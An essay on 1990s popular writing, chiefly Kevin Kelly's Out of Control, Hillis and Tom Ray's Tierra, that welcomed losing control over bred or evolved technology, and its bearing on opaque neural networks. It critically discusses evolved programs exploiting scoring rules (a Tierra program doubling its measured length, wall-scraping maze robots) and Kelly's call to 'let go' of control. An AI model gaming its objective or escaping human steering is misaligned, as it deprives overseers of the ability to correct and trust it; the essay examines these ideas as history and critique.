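# 1990s popular writing that welcomed loss of control over evolved technology, and its bearing on opaque AI

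## What the writers claimed and where they came from

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a loose group of American journalists, computer scientists and biologists told general readers that people would soon stop designing their most capable machines and programs and start growing them, much as farmers breed livestock. Their evidence came from small laboratory demonstrations, such as programs that copied themselves or sorting routines that improved over thousands of generations. Many of these writers conceded that nobody would fully understand or direct such technology, and some of them welcomed this. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known statement of these ideas in *Out of Control* (1994). The computer scientists Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier were among the critics who responded, both in 2000. The dispute has since revived because engineers train neural networks on data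 instead of writing them by hand, and cannot explain in detail what the training produces.

### A claim in three parts

This writing mixes three claims. The first is that engineers will breed their most complex systems. The second is that nobody, including the breeders, will fully understand the results. The third is a value judgement that this loss of control is worth accepting, or even welcoming.

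The usual argument for breeding was complexity. W. Daniel Hillis, who had founded the Thinking Machines Corporation to build computers with thousands of processors working at once, made this argument in *Close to the Singularity* (1995). He wrote that an engineer who wants a thinking machine has to divide it into boxes (a vision box, a grammar box), hand each to a team, and fix in advance how the boxes will connect. Hillis doubted that the brain divides so neatly. He guessed that ordinary engineering could build a mind in principle but would take three hundred years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime. Evolution had already produced minds without any such plan, so he proposed to run evolution inside a computer. But even if his guess about engineering is right, it is little evidence of how fast evolution would be.

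Hillis drew on his experience of evolving programs. He could not explain how they worked, and he relied on them because they passed tests. In an interview for Web of Stories, he extended the point to neural networks, saying that researchers know in principle how such a network recognises objects but would struggle to explain how it recognises any particular one.

The writers differed in how they viewed the loss of control. Hillis found the prospect "both frightening and exciting". Kelly, in *Out of Control*, wrote that people who want the power of organic machines must give them guidelines and self-governance and "relinquish some of our total control". A reviewer for Mediamatic, a Dutch arts magazine, left out the qualifier "some", describing a future in which artificial systems grow steadily more independent of people and reporting that Kelly thought this was worth accepting for the sake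 of progress.

A reader can accept one of the three claims and reject the others. Breeding might be the best method, and people might still come to understand its products by studying them, as biologists do with animals they did not design. Someone who accepts both forecasts may still think the benefits do not justify what is lost.

### Emergence and artificial life

The claims shared the idea of emergence, in which many interacting parts together produce behaviour that nobody wrote into any one of them. Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, explained it with the example of a snowflake. Fairly simple rules govern the forces between water molecules, yet they produce six-sided crystals, whirlpools and a sudden boiling point, which nobody would guess from reading the rules.

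Artificial life researchers applied the idea on purpose. They study life-like processes, such as reproduction and evolution, that they create in software, hardware or chemistry. Christopher Langton, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, organised the field's first workshop there in September 1987. Craig Reynolds, who worked for the computer maker Symbolics, brought film of animated birds he called boids. He had given each bird a few instructions: look out for obstacles, don't bump into a neighbour, and don't stray too far from the others. Following these, the birds flocked. In one unscripted moment, a flock divided to pass a pillar, and a single bird hit the pillar, fluttered, and struggled on behind the rest.

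Popular writers often went from saying that nobody had scripted a behaviour to saying that nobody could understand it. The boids are a counterexample, since Reynolds could read his own rules and trace why the flock held together. Mitchell (1995), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, made this objection when she reviewed Kelly's book for *Technology Review*. She wrote that Kelly gave the impression that life arises from many connected parts "somehow, magically, in a way beyond understanding", and that he left out the aim of science, which is to find the mechanism. Seven years earlier, Hillis had written that emergence is a seductive idea because it offers the hope of building intelligence without first understanding it, but that the concept by itself gives a builder no guidance on how to construct such a system and no insight into why it would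 work.

### Breeding a program, training a network

The genetic algorithm supplied the missing guidance. John Holland of the University of Michigan first described it in the 1960s, to study adaptation in nature and bring it into computers. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes the standard procedure. The program starts with a random population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 1s and 0s, and scores each one. It then picks pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores. It cuts both parents at a random point and swaps the tails (crossover), occasionally flips a bit (mutation), and replaces the old population with the offspring. Each round is a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

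As a toy example, suppose a program has to find a string of six bits with as many 1s as possible. The program's only measure of a good string is a rule that counts 1s. It starts with a population of four strings that contain ten 1s in total, and each string's chance of becoming a parent is its share of those ten.

| Starting string | Score | Chance at each draw | Times drawn (one possible outcome) |
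|---|---|---|---|
| 010010 | 2 | 20% | 1 |
| 110100 | 3 | 30% | 1 |
| 000100 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 101011 | 4 | 40% | 2 |

The lowest-scoring string leaves no offspring. The algorithm pairs 101011 with 110100 and cuts both after the second bit. Swapping the tails gives 100100, which scores 2, and 111011, which scores 5, more than either parent. It also pairs 101011 with 010010 and cuts both after the fourth bit, which gives 101010 and 010011, each scoring 3. A mutation then flips the second bit of 101010 to give 111010, which scores 4. In one generation the average score has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best from 4 to 5.

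The improvement was partly luck. If the first cut had fallen one place later, the children would have scored 3 and 4, and the best string would have been no better than before. Mitchell notes that two runs from different random starting points will generally differ in their details, so researchers often report averages over many runs.

Real problems use longer strings. In one of Mitchell's examples, two bits stand for a robot's move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits encode a route of 100 moves through a maze. Anyone can replay the winning route, but the string contains no reasons for its turns. The score depends only on how close to the exit the robot ends up, so a robot that scrapes along every wall does as well as a careful one that stops at the same spot. Breeding therefore moves the human work from designing the solution to designing the score. As Hillis put it, "I defined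 what I wanted to accomplish, not how to accomplish it."

A neural network gets its behaviour differently, through gradual adjustment of the connections between many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths (the weights), adds them up, and passes the sum on through a simple function. The weights start out random. During training, the program feeds in an example and measures the error between the output and the wanted one. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, a single connection with weight 0.5 and input 2 gives an output of 1. If the wanted output is 3, the squared error is 4, and at that point it falls at a rate of 8 per unit of added weight. Adding one-tenth of that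 rate, 0.8, brings the weight to 1.3, the output to 2.6 and the error to 0.16. Training a large language model repeats this process over billions of weights and enormous quantities of text, with the next fragment of the text as the wanted output.

A genetic algorithm compares the scores of many candidate solutions, while ordinary network training adjusts one network by following a calculated slope. In both, people choose the goal and the raw material, but nobody writes the solution.

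### Four things "control" can mean

Kelly wrote of relinquishing some control but did not say which kind. "Control" covers at least four abilities, and a maker can keep one while losing another.

Explaining a system means giving the reasons for its behaviour well enough to say what would change if part of it were different. Reynolds could do this for his boids, but Hillis could not for his evolved programs.

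It is sometimes possible to predict what a system will do without fully explaining it. Hillis's example was fluid flow. Physicists had known the governing equations for almost a century but could solve them only in a few simple cases, so they simulated the flow. A crude model, in which identical particles bounce around a hexagonal grid and conserve energy and the number of particles, reproduced whirlpools and even turbulence. Hillis cautioned that the physicists who built the model knew a lot about fluids, which helped them choose which features to keep. Testing an evolved program allows a similar kind of prediction, but it is reliable only for conditions that resemble the tests.

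Steering a system means getting it to do what one wants, correcting it, and stopping it. Farmers steered plants and animals for thousands of years without being able to explain how they worked. Kelly's examples in *Out of Control* are the herb gatherers who turned the root of a wild weed into the carrot and the cattle breeders who enlarged the udder, all without knowing about genes. A person who writes the scoring rule of a genetic algorithm steers programs in the same way while they are being bred. Changing one particular behavior of the finished program is harder if nobody knows which part produces it.

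Answering for a system means accepting the blame when it does harm, and paying for or repairing the damage. Law and custom determine who must do this. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite he neither foresaw nor could prevent, while a company may disown a product it understands perfectly.

Breeding a technology first puts at risk our ability to explain it, and the most persuasive passages in this literature are about that loss. Because "control" covers all four kinds of loss, a writer can lead readers who accept this one to accept the other three, where the stakes are higher and the evidence is usually thinner.

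### From the communes to *Wired*

The liking for systems with nobody in charge had a history. *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) begins in the winter of 1964, when students at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they feared that the country's political leaders treated them as bits of data. Thirty years later, the computer stood for personal freedom. Turner thinks smaller and cheaper machines explain only part of this change, since a computer network need not flatten a hierarchy, so he looks at the people who gave the machines their new meaning.

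Military laboratories of the Second World War and the cold war produced cybernetics, which described machines, organisms and societies as systems that process information and regulate themselves by feedback. Between 1967 and 1970 tens of thousands of young Americans set out to found communes. They distrusted party politics and hoped to change society through tools and new ways of thinking, and many read Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind cybernetics. In 1968 Stewart Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them, which listed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside Wiener's books and Hewlett-Packard calculators. In 1985 Brand brought the same mix of people together on the WELL, an early online service. In 1993 members of his circle helped create *Wired*. Kelly became its executive editor after editing the *Whole Earth Review*, a successor to the catalogue.

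*Wired* combined the idea of a self-regulating world with the politics of deregulation, and put the Republican congressman Newt Gingrich on one cover. Turner argues that this wing of the counterculture had embraced technology and enterprise from early on, rather than being captured by business. *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Turner relies largely on texts and rhetoric, so his case is stronger on how a vocabulary spread than on how many readers took it seriously. Reviewing Kelly eleven years before Turner's book, Mitchell traced the same ancestry in the sciences. Artificial life and neighbouring fields, in Mitchell's account, had revived a cybernetic enthusiasm that faded in the 1970s, and sometimes failed to acknowledge the debt.

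The scientists and the writers met in person. The Santa Fe Institute co-sponsored Langton's 1987 workshop with a Los Alamos research centre and Apple Computer, and Kelly attended and photographed the exhibits. Turner observes that Brand, Kelly and their colleagues helped to build the communities they reported on, which is useful to know when weighing this literature. Some of the praise for Kelly's book also came from inside the circle. Brand endorsed it, and Rheingold, another Whole Earth writer, called it a reply to Brand's old motto, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it". The motto is an odd source for a book about letting go, because it is about mastery. Rheingold also reported Kelly's remark that he could have called the book *Whole Systems*.

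Publishers had found a market by then. Mitchell mentions a proliferation of popular books on complexity, and Addison-Wesley published Kelly's at $28. John Brockman, a literary agent who specialised in science, argued in *The Third Culture* that scientists who wrote for the public were taking over from literary intellectuals the job of telling people who they are. Simon & Schuster published the book in 1995. Brockman called Brand the most influential thinker in America when he introduced *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*, a chapter of Turner's history, on his Edge website. Many general readers first encountered Hillis's argument for breeding a mind in Brockman's book. Hillis's chapter opens with a tribute from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and then Hillis describes his experiments in the first person.

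## Science journalists and the Tierra program, 1992

Science journalists had already brought this work to general readers three years before Brockman's book. Steven Levy, Mitchell Waldrop and Roger Lewin each published a book on it in 1992. Waldrop told the story of the Santa Fe Institute through a few of its people. Plexus Institute's *Complexity*, a summary of his book, lists them as the economist Brian Arthur, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and Christopher Langton. Waldrop described an "edge of chaos" between rigid order and turbulence, and claimed that only there can a complex system be "spontaneous, adaptive, and alive" (quoted in Domsalla, *Complexity Precis*). Lewin's book, also called *Complexity*, relied on interviews with scientists, and Inayatullah's *Evolution and Complexity* (1994) lists the ecologist Tom Ray among them. Publishers Weekly's *Complexity*, a review of Lewin's book,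 suggested that the new field might do for life science what quantum mechanics had done for physics.

Levy's *Artificial life* (1992) gives a long account of Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs. Ray, then an assistant professor at the University of Delaware, first ran it in his apartment in January 1990. He published his methods and results a year before Levy's book came out, so readers can compare the journalist's version with the scientist's.

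### How Tierra worked

A genetic algorithm needs a person to write its scoring rule. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, thought this made such systems a dead end, because the programmer decides in advance what counts as success. His own programs copied themselves and had no scoring rule, so those that left the most copies became common.

Ray set aside a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions and called it the soup. No program could write to the part another program occupied, but any program could read and run the code there. The system gave every program short turns on the processor. When programs filled about 80 percent of the soup, a routine that Ray named the reaper began deleting them, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone. With turns of equal length, a program that copied itself in fewer steps had an advantage.

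Ray deliberately introduced errors to create variation. The system flipped one random bit in the soup for roughly every 10,000 instructions it executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray invented a language of only 32 instructions, in which a program finds its own parts by searching for a pattern instead of an exact address.

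That language ran only on a simulated computer. According to Levy, Ray had first planned to use an isolated personal computer with metal bars over its disk drive, until Langton and his Los Alamos colleague Doyne Farmer suggested the simulation. Ray explained in his paper that programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate, whereas inside Tierra they were as harmless as the text in a word processor. He could still stop his programs, although he no longer told them what to do.

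### From 80 instructions to 22

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It had 80 instructions, and he meant it only for debugging the system. It finds the addresses of its own beginning and end, subtracts them to get its length, reserves that much memory, calls a procedure that copies it there one instruction at a time, and then releases the copy as a new program. The first copy takes 839 steps.

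Ray marked places in the code with patterns built from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. The pattern 1110 marked the program's end, and 1100 marked its copy procedure. A single bit flip can turn 1100 into 1110. The program's search for its end then stops too early, so it measures itself as 45 instructions long and makes offspring of that length, without a copy procedure. When one of these offspring needs to copy itself, it searches neighbouring memory, finds the copy procedure of an intact program and runs it. Ray called such programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions, or about 15 minutes on his laptop.

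Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. Ray put one parasite between two resistant programs, and it multiplied a little before dying out. Alongside the ancestor program, the same parasite persisted indefinitely. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live alongside the resistant programs, though Ray did not know where seven of its instructions had come from.

Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites appeared later still. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure doesn't return control to the parasite as it normally would, but jumps to the hyper-parasite's own code. That code measures the hyper-parasite again and overwrites the parasite's record of its own position and length. The parasite's processor time then goes into copying the hyper-parasite.

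| Instructions | Ray's name for it | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Uses its own code, written by Ray |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
| 79 | Immune host | Uses its own code; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| 51 | Parasite that circumvents immunity | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure, even among the immune hosts tested |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Uses its own code, and also the processor time of parasites |
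| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Copies itself only when a similar program lies next to it |
| 27 | Cheater | Seizes control as it passes between two social programs |
| 22 | Shortest independent replicator, in Ray's account to Kelly | Uses its own code |

The Tierra result most often told as a marvel is a complete self-copying program of 22 instructions. Ray told Kelly that he had hoped evolution might trim his program to about 75 instructions, left Tierra running overnight, and found the 22-instruction version in the morning. The Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the new program reproduced almost six times faster than the original.

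Ray said the 22-instruction program baffled him, but he later worked out its method and described it on the computer network. A student at MIT who saw the description but, as Ray put it, "somehow didn't get the code" tried to rebuild the program by hand and could do no better than 31 instructions. Kelly concluded that "What humans can't engineer, evolution can", but one ecologist and one student are a small sample for that claim. The episode is better evidence that a person can explain an evolved program without having predicted it. Ray did this by reading the program's code, and he could also trace the parasite to a single flipped bit. The obstacle was the number of programs to read. His system saved more than 29,000 self-copying variants, and Levy notes that he examined only a small percentage of the more evolved ones closely.

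### How the journalists told it

Levy correctly reported that the ancestor has 80 instructions, the parasite 45 and the cheater 27, and his count of saved variants matches Ray's. He also reported that Ray's colleagues had laughed at the idea and that Ray had expected years of work before anything evolved.

Levy's account becomes unreliable where he explains what the programs do. He wrote that hyper-parasites constantly examined themselves "to see whether parasites were present" and attacked when they detected one. In Ray's description, the hyper-parasite detects nothing and runs the same steps whether or not a parasite is using them. Levy also wrote that immune hosts "hide" by no longer leaving their location where a parasite can read it. He may have heard this from Ray in conversation, but Ray's passage on immunity reports only the outcome of the test. Kelly went further, using the word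 "lying" for a program of 36 instructions that doubled its measured length and so received the processor time due to a program of 72. In that run Ray had set the system to allocate time in proportion to length, so the program benefited from a rule Ray had written.

The literary scholar Hayles points out in *Narratives of Artificial Life* that Tierra's output was a set of bar graphs showing how many programs of each length existed over time. The struggle among creatures came from people reading the code and telling a story about it. A promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute gave the programs ant-like bodies and showed the reaper as a death's head. Hayles treats the biological names as part of the project from the start, rather than decoration journalists added later, because Ray designed Tierra to behave in ways that would justify them.

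The term "parasite" is largely justified. The 45-instruction program cannot copy itself alone, and its numbers rise and fall with those of its hosts in cycles like those of predators and prey. Ray also started a community with self-copying programs of twenty different lengths, and after 30 million instructions eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, sixteen remained, counting the parasite. Levy quotes him saying that a predator doubles diversity "Just as in natural ecological communities", which is a broad claim to base on this one comparison.

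Some critics suspected that Ray had built the ancestor to produce these communities. He denied this to the Daily Telegraph (1993), and his paper supports him about the ancestor. But he also wrote the rule that lets one program run another's code, and without it there could be no parasites. Levy leaves this out when he says the arms race arose "without any manipulation whatsoever".

Whether Tierra's programs were alive depended on Ray's definition, which counted a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Anyone could check the copying, but a few runs could not establish open-endedness, which is a claim about what a system will go on producing. Popular accounts gave readers the conclusion with less of the definition. Langton told Time, in *In Search of Artificial Life*, that "Artificial life will be genuine life." Reviewing Levy in *Virtual 'Life' Evolves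 in the Lab*, Garfinkel (1992) wrote that scientists could now simulate life so faithfully that telling simulation from reality might no longer be worthwhile.

### The Cambrian explosion and the long runs

Ray's goal was the Cambrian explosion, the sudden appearance of many new body plans, which he dated to some 600 million years ago. He wrote that Tierra was "still falling far short" of it. Levy repeated the goal with some care, but described the long runs as "genetic explosions" that seemed to call for "Wagnerian fanfares".

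Ray's own report of those runs is more mixed. When he set the system to favour neither large nor small programs, program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over. Those communities alternated between calm and upheaval, but Ray had not seen them settle at substantially larger or smaller sizes. Two communities died out after long periods, apparently because their programs had grown too long to copy themselves accurately. In a run that favoured large programs, lengths passed 23,000 instructions, and Ray called this growth apparently open-ended. New lengths kept appearing, with 366 in a run of 526 million instructions and 1,180 in one of 2.56 billion, though a program can change its length without doing anything new.

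Ray's longest run in the 1991 paper was 2.86 billion instructions. By 1994 he had completed a run of 15 billion, which produced the program that doubled its length, a new ability but hardly a new kind of organism. Kelly wondered whether the programs might invent multicellular bodies if Tierra ran forever, but reported that Ray had never let it run for months or years. Ray told the Daily Telegraph that many-celled creatures would need ten and preferably a hundred times more computing power. In 1994, as Hayles recounts, he proposed running Tierra across the Internet, on computers whose owners were asleep. So the early runs show bursts of novelty followed by long plateaus, and nobody had yet tested whether a much larger or longer run would get past the plateaus.

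Levy also wrote that Ray, like Hillis, who had evolved sorting programs, believed digital evolution could drive practical programming in the next century. He quoted the biologist Graham Bell, who thought Tierra made it possible to evolve efficient algorithms "for any purpose". Tierra's programs, however, became efficient at copying themselves and had been given no other task. To get useful work from such programs, someone has to set a goal for them. Ray himself cited a warning from the theorist Peter Cariani that devices that set their own criteria of success would not serve our purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours.

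Ray's plans for commercial use were cautious. He told Kelly that programs should be bred in back rooms, and that developers should "neuter" a program before customers received it, so that it could not evolve in use. Rheingold was less sure that people would keep that much control. Introducing Levy's excerpt in the Whole Earth Review, he wrote that "Meat evolution is designing its way out of existence", and urged people to decide, before they lost control of the process, whether to create possible successors.

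### Horgan's criticism and the scientists' replies

By 1995 some scientists in the Santa Fe circle were complaining too. Horgan (1995) quoted Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the institute, in the Scientific American article *From Complexity to Perplexity*. Cowan said that too many researchers immediately treated a simulation as a decent model because it looked like something in nature, when the likeness was usually accidental. He called this the reminiscence syndrome.

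Horgan thought the whole field rested on a faulty syllogism. Simple rules can produce complicated patterns in a computer, and the world contains complicated patterns, so simple rules must underlie them. The conclusion does not follow, because different causes can produce the same pattern. Horgan's example was the bell curve, which fits both human intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies. He also cited a paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system true, since our knowledge of such systems is always partial. Experiments by James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell did not support the findings behind Waldrop's theme, the edge of chaos.

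The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith gave the most quoted verdict, calling artificial life "basically a fact-free science". Three years earlier, Levy had written that Ray won Maynard Smith's respect with Tierra. The two reports are compatible, since a biologist can admire one program but not its field, and Horgan did not discuss Tierra by name.

If Tierra is a model of how life on Earth diversified, then its resemblance to predator cycles or the fossil record is weak evidence, for the reason Cowan gave. Tierra is stronger as a proof of possibility. It shows that copying, errors and scarce space can produce parasites that nobody designed, at least where programs can run each other's code, and showing this requires no facts about rainforests. Bell had praised it on this ground, as a logical demonstration that Darwinian evolution works. Ray defended Tierra differently, saying that he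 was synthesising life, not simulating it. Hayles observes that if the programs are themselves alive, the objection that a result is a mere artefact of the simulation disappears. But this defence rests on Ray's definition of life, and a critic who rejects that definition has no reason to accept the defence.

The scientists Horgan interviewed gave different answers. The physicist Per Bak predicted that work on complex systems would turn biology and economics into hard sciences. Langton seemed ready to accept less rigour, and suggested science might become more like poetry. Kauffman conceded much of the point, saying he sometimes could not tell where talk about the world ended and "really neat computer games" began. Arthur blamed the press, saying, "Ninety percent of it came from journalists."

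The dramatic claims about Tierra are hard to attribute to journalists alone. Levy and Kelly supplied the talk of explosions and lies, but Ray had already written, in a scientific volume that Langton co-edited, that "it is rather easy to create life".

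## Kevin Kelly's Out of Control (1994)

Ray and Langton made their claims about programs in a laboratory. In *Out of Control*, Kelly used Tierra and many other projects to argue about how people should build everything complicated, including telephone networks, aircraft software and drugs. He argued that machines and living things are becoming alike; that large systems have to be distributed, with no central controller; that the benefits of distributed systems come with drawbacks; that breeding can produce things that engineers cannot; and that people have to give up control in return.

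### The made and the born

Kelly wrote his opening chapter inside a sealed glass cottage at Biosphere 2, an experiment with closed ecological systems in Arizona. Plants, marsh microbes and machinery recycled his air and water, and neither the plants nor the machines could have kept him alive on their own. He thought living things and machines were merging in the same way, less visibly, across the world. Engineers had begun to give machines some traits of organisms, such as self-copying, limited self-repair and partial learning, while genetic engineers treated organisms as something to design.

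Few readers would dispute that each side was borrowing from the other, but Kelly then makes a much stronger claim, that only the logic of living things can produce a thinking device, "or even a workable system of any magnitude". His own examples count against it. In chapter 15 he describes the software that routed long-distance telephone calls, about 2 million lines of code. Three faulty lines caused a series of national outages in the summer of 1990, which Kelly cites to show that engineers were losing control of software of this size. But this large system usually worked, and somebody traced the fault to three lines.

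Kelly used the word "vivisystem" for any lifelike system, made or born. In chapter 2, he gives such systems four features: nobody imposes control from the centre, the members act on their own internal rules and local conditions, they have many connections to one another, and they influence each other in every direction at once. A beehive, an economy and a brain all qualify. He admits that nobody had systematically examined how much each feature matters. He also says that every real system mixes the swarm and the clock, which exist in pure form only in theory.

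Kelly gives two reasons why large systems have to be distributed. In his closing chapter, he argues that fast-moving problems in a dense network bypass any central authority, so the parts that meet a problem have to deal with it. He limits this claim to conditions of rapid, massive and varied change, which many large systems do not face. He also argues that a complex system works only if it grew out of simpler systems that already worked. That may be good advice, but an engineer with full authority over a project can also follow it, by testing each module before adding the next.

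### Ten properties and a rule

The core of chapter 2 is a list of what swarm systems offer and what they cost.

| | Property | Kelly's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Adaptable | The whole can survive while parts die or change to meet new conditions. A clockwork system adjusts only to conditions its maker foresaw. |
| Benefit | Evolvable | Adaptation can shift over time from one part of the system to another, such as from the body to the genes. |
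| Benefit | Resilient | Spare parts absorb small failures, and a big failure in one part is a small one at the next level up. |
| Benefit | Boundless | Order helps to create more order, with no fixed limit. |
| Benefit | Novelty | Small causes can have large effects, the parts can combine in countless ways, and the system tolerates individual variation. |
| Drawback | Nonoptimal | Duplication wastes resources. A frog lays thousands of eggs for a couple of offspring. |
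| Drawback | Noncontrollable | Nobody is in charge. People can only push at certain points, as a shepherd uses a dog to move sheep. |
| Drawback | Nonpredictable | The system can develop in ways that nobody foresees. |
| Drawback | Nonunderstandable | Causes run sideways and in circles, so nobody can find what triggered an event. |
| Drawback | Nonimmediate | A complex swarm needs time to settle before it works. |

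Kelly calls these "apparent" disadvantages, and he treats them as inseparable from the advantages. The control trade-off depends on whether the two are really linked. Resilience and waste plainly are, because the spare parts that keep a swarm running after a failure also make it wasteful. But Kelly shows no such link between being adaptable and being impossible to understand. Reynolds's simulated birds, for example, got round a pillar by following rules that fit in a sentence.

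From the list, Kelly draws a rule of thumb that jobs demanding supreme control call for "clockware", sequential systems designed to be predictable, while jobs demanding supreme adaptability call for "swarmware". Most jobs need some of each, so he expects the best tool for most of them to be a hybrid. His example of a good trade is the Internet, then about 17 million computers, whose users put up with worms and unexplained local outages because the network as a whole does not go down. With autonomous robots, he bets that people will instead give up some adaptability to keep the machines from acting beyond full human control.

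The rule is sensible, but it gives little help with the hybrids, which Kelly thought would be the usual case. An aircraft, for example, has to adjust to gusts of wind and also obey its pilot, so someone has to decide which parts of its software may adapt. Kelly offers no method for deciding. He does hold makers responsible for what their systems do, even though he accepts losing some ability to explain, predict and steer them. "Whether we understand a system or not, we are responsible for it," he writes, adding that understanding would help.

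Kelly also remarks that people have always accepted the drawbacks of biological systems without weighing them, because they had no alternative. This weakens his comparison between swarms and farm animals, because a builder who can choose clockware has an alternative and so has to justify accepting the drawbacks.

### Five thousand pilots

Kelly's main example of a system with nobody in charge is an event at a 1991 computer graphics conference in Las Vegas. Just under 5,000 people sat in a dark hall holding cardboard wands, red on one side and green on the other. A camera picked out each wand, and software by Loren Carpenter, a graphics specialist, used the number showing each colour to control what appeared on a big screen.

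Carpenter started with the video game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. Each half of the hall controlled one paddle, which rose when more people showed red and fell when more showed green. As Kelly tells it, the crowd played reasonably well, and when Carpenter sped up the ball, it adjusted within a second or two. He then put a map of the seats on the screen, drew a circle on it and asked the audience to make a green 5 inside it. People who thought their seats were part of the figure turned their wands to green, a rough shape appeared, and people at its edges corrected it.

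Then he loaded a flight simulator. The left half of the hall controlled the plane's roll and the right half its pitch. The first landing attempt went wrong, with people shouting for red or green as the plane lurched from side to side. They pulled up, circled and came in crooked again. On the second climb the plane began to roll, and the crowd completed the roll and gave itself a standing ovation.

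Kelly explains why the crowd could play Pong but could not land a plane. A plane responds some time after the pilot moves the controls, so the crowd kept correcting errors that earlier corrections were already fixing. Simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose the plane tilts by 10 degrees, and on every turn the crowd votes for a correction equal to the tilt it sees. If corrections work at once, the plane is level after one turn. If each correction takes effect one turn late, the tilt goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, and never settles. If the crowd votes for only half the correction, the tilt goes 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0, and the swings die away, which suggests that smaller corrections might have helped the crowd land.

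Kelly's commentary goes further than his evidence. He writes that the crowd decided to pull up "without lateral communication", shortly after describing people shouting instructions across the hall. He also writes that the thought of rolling the plane struck all 5,000 minds at once, but the software counted wands, so a majority could roll the plane. The event also involved control, since Carpenter chose the games, wrote the rule for counting votes and decided which half of the hall would steer what. Kelly does point out that the people, unlike birds in a flock, could see the pattern they were making.

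The demonstration supports the rule of thumb rather well. The crowd did best at tasks where averaged input and quick corrections were good enough. Kelly concedes that a group mind is a liability when landing a plane.

### The price of evolution

Kelly is less cautious in Chapter 15, which is about breeding. One of his arguments concerns computers that run many operations at once. He writes that nobody can check software for such a machine by stepping through it, because it has no single sequence of steps. Ray told him that programming a massively parallel machine was probably beyond people, and that evolution was the natural way to do it. Kelly concluded that people should keep to small, elegant systems and leave the big, untidy ones to evolution. Engineers have since written a great deal of software for parallel machines, including the programs that train neural networks, so the task was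 difficult but not beyond people.

Kelly's example outside computing was drug discovery. A laboratory makes billions of random molecules and washes them over a target, which he compares to a lock. Most wash away, but one that fits a single part of the lock sticks. The laboratory then makes a billion variations of that molecule and repeats the wash. In fewer than ten rounds, he writes, the process finds a molecule that fits every part. He says that such a drug works although "we have no idea of how or why". But by his own account, researchers first isolate the mechanism of the disease and choose the target on that basis. They therefore know what the drug binds to and why they chose that target, though they may not know why the drug's shape fits.

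Kelly ends the chapter by predicting that nobody will understand the evolved software that flies Danny Hillis's aeroplane, but that it will work flawlessly. He also predicts that nobody will be able to repair the living telephone software imagined by the computer scientist David Ackley, but that it will heal itself. He urges readers to "let go" and says that new worlds will blossom.

In Chapter 2, by contrast, Kelly warned that emergent novelty is fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control. He also assigned jobs that need supreme control to clockware, and flying passengers looks like such a job. Chapter 15 is even internally inconsistent, because in the same pages Kelly said that evolution dilutes precision, predictability and correctness, and software that has lost some correctness may not work flawlessly.

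Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish breeding a program from letting it evolve in use. A company could breed flight software against harsh tests, then freeze the winning program and install it, so that it would not change in flight. Passengers' safety would then depend on whether the tests had covered the conditions the plane meets. Ackley's telephone system is harder to reconcile with chapter 2, because it would keep changing while people relied on it.

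Kelly qualifies his argument by writing that the trouble with evolution "is not entirely out of our control" and that breeders give up only some control. His tone is inconsistent, though. He calls the loss of control "a great bargain" at the end of the first chapter, but at the end of chapter 15 he calls the exchange of control for power "a devil's bargain" for people who like control.

### Kauffman's answer

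Shortly before that ending, Kelly recounts a lecture by Stuart Kauffman, a biologist from the Santa Fe circle. A student could see how to evolve what one wants, but asked how to be sure of not getting what one doesn't want. "You can't," Kauffman replied. Kelly explains that breeders can describe what they want narrowly enough to select for it, but often don't know what they don't want, or would need an impossibly long list to describe it.

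The maze robots from the first section illustrate this. Suppose a breeder gives each robot 100 points and subtracts one for every square between where it stops and the exit. A robot that scrapes the walls 30 times and stops two squares short scores 98. A robot that touches nothing and stops three squares short scores 97, so the scraper is more likely to leave offspring. If the breeder also subtracts a point for every ten scrapes, the scores become 95 and 97, and the careful robot wins. But the breeder had to think of penalizing scrapes, and if the new favourite drains its battery or knocks over a lamp, its score will not change until somebody notices and adds another deduction.

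Kauffman was therefore right that scoring cannot rule out harms nobody has thought of, but wrong if he meant that breeders cannot select against unwanted traits at all. Earlier in the same chapter, Kelly describes how laboratories could breed a vaccine by evolving an imitation of a virus and choosing a version without the parts that cause fatal symptoms. He names Kauffman as the principal patent holder of Darwin Molecule, a company that had raised several million dollars to breed drugs. Drug makers cannot list every possible side effect in advance either, which is one reason they run trials before selling a drug.

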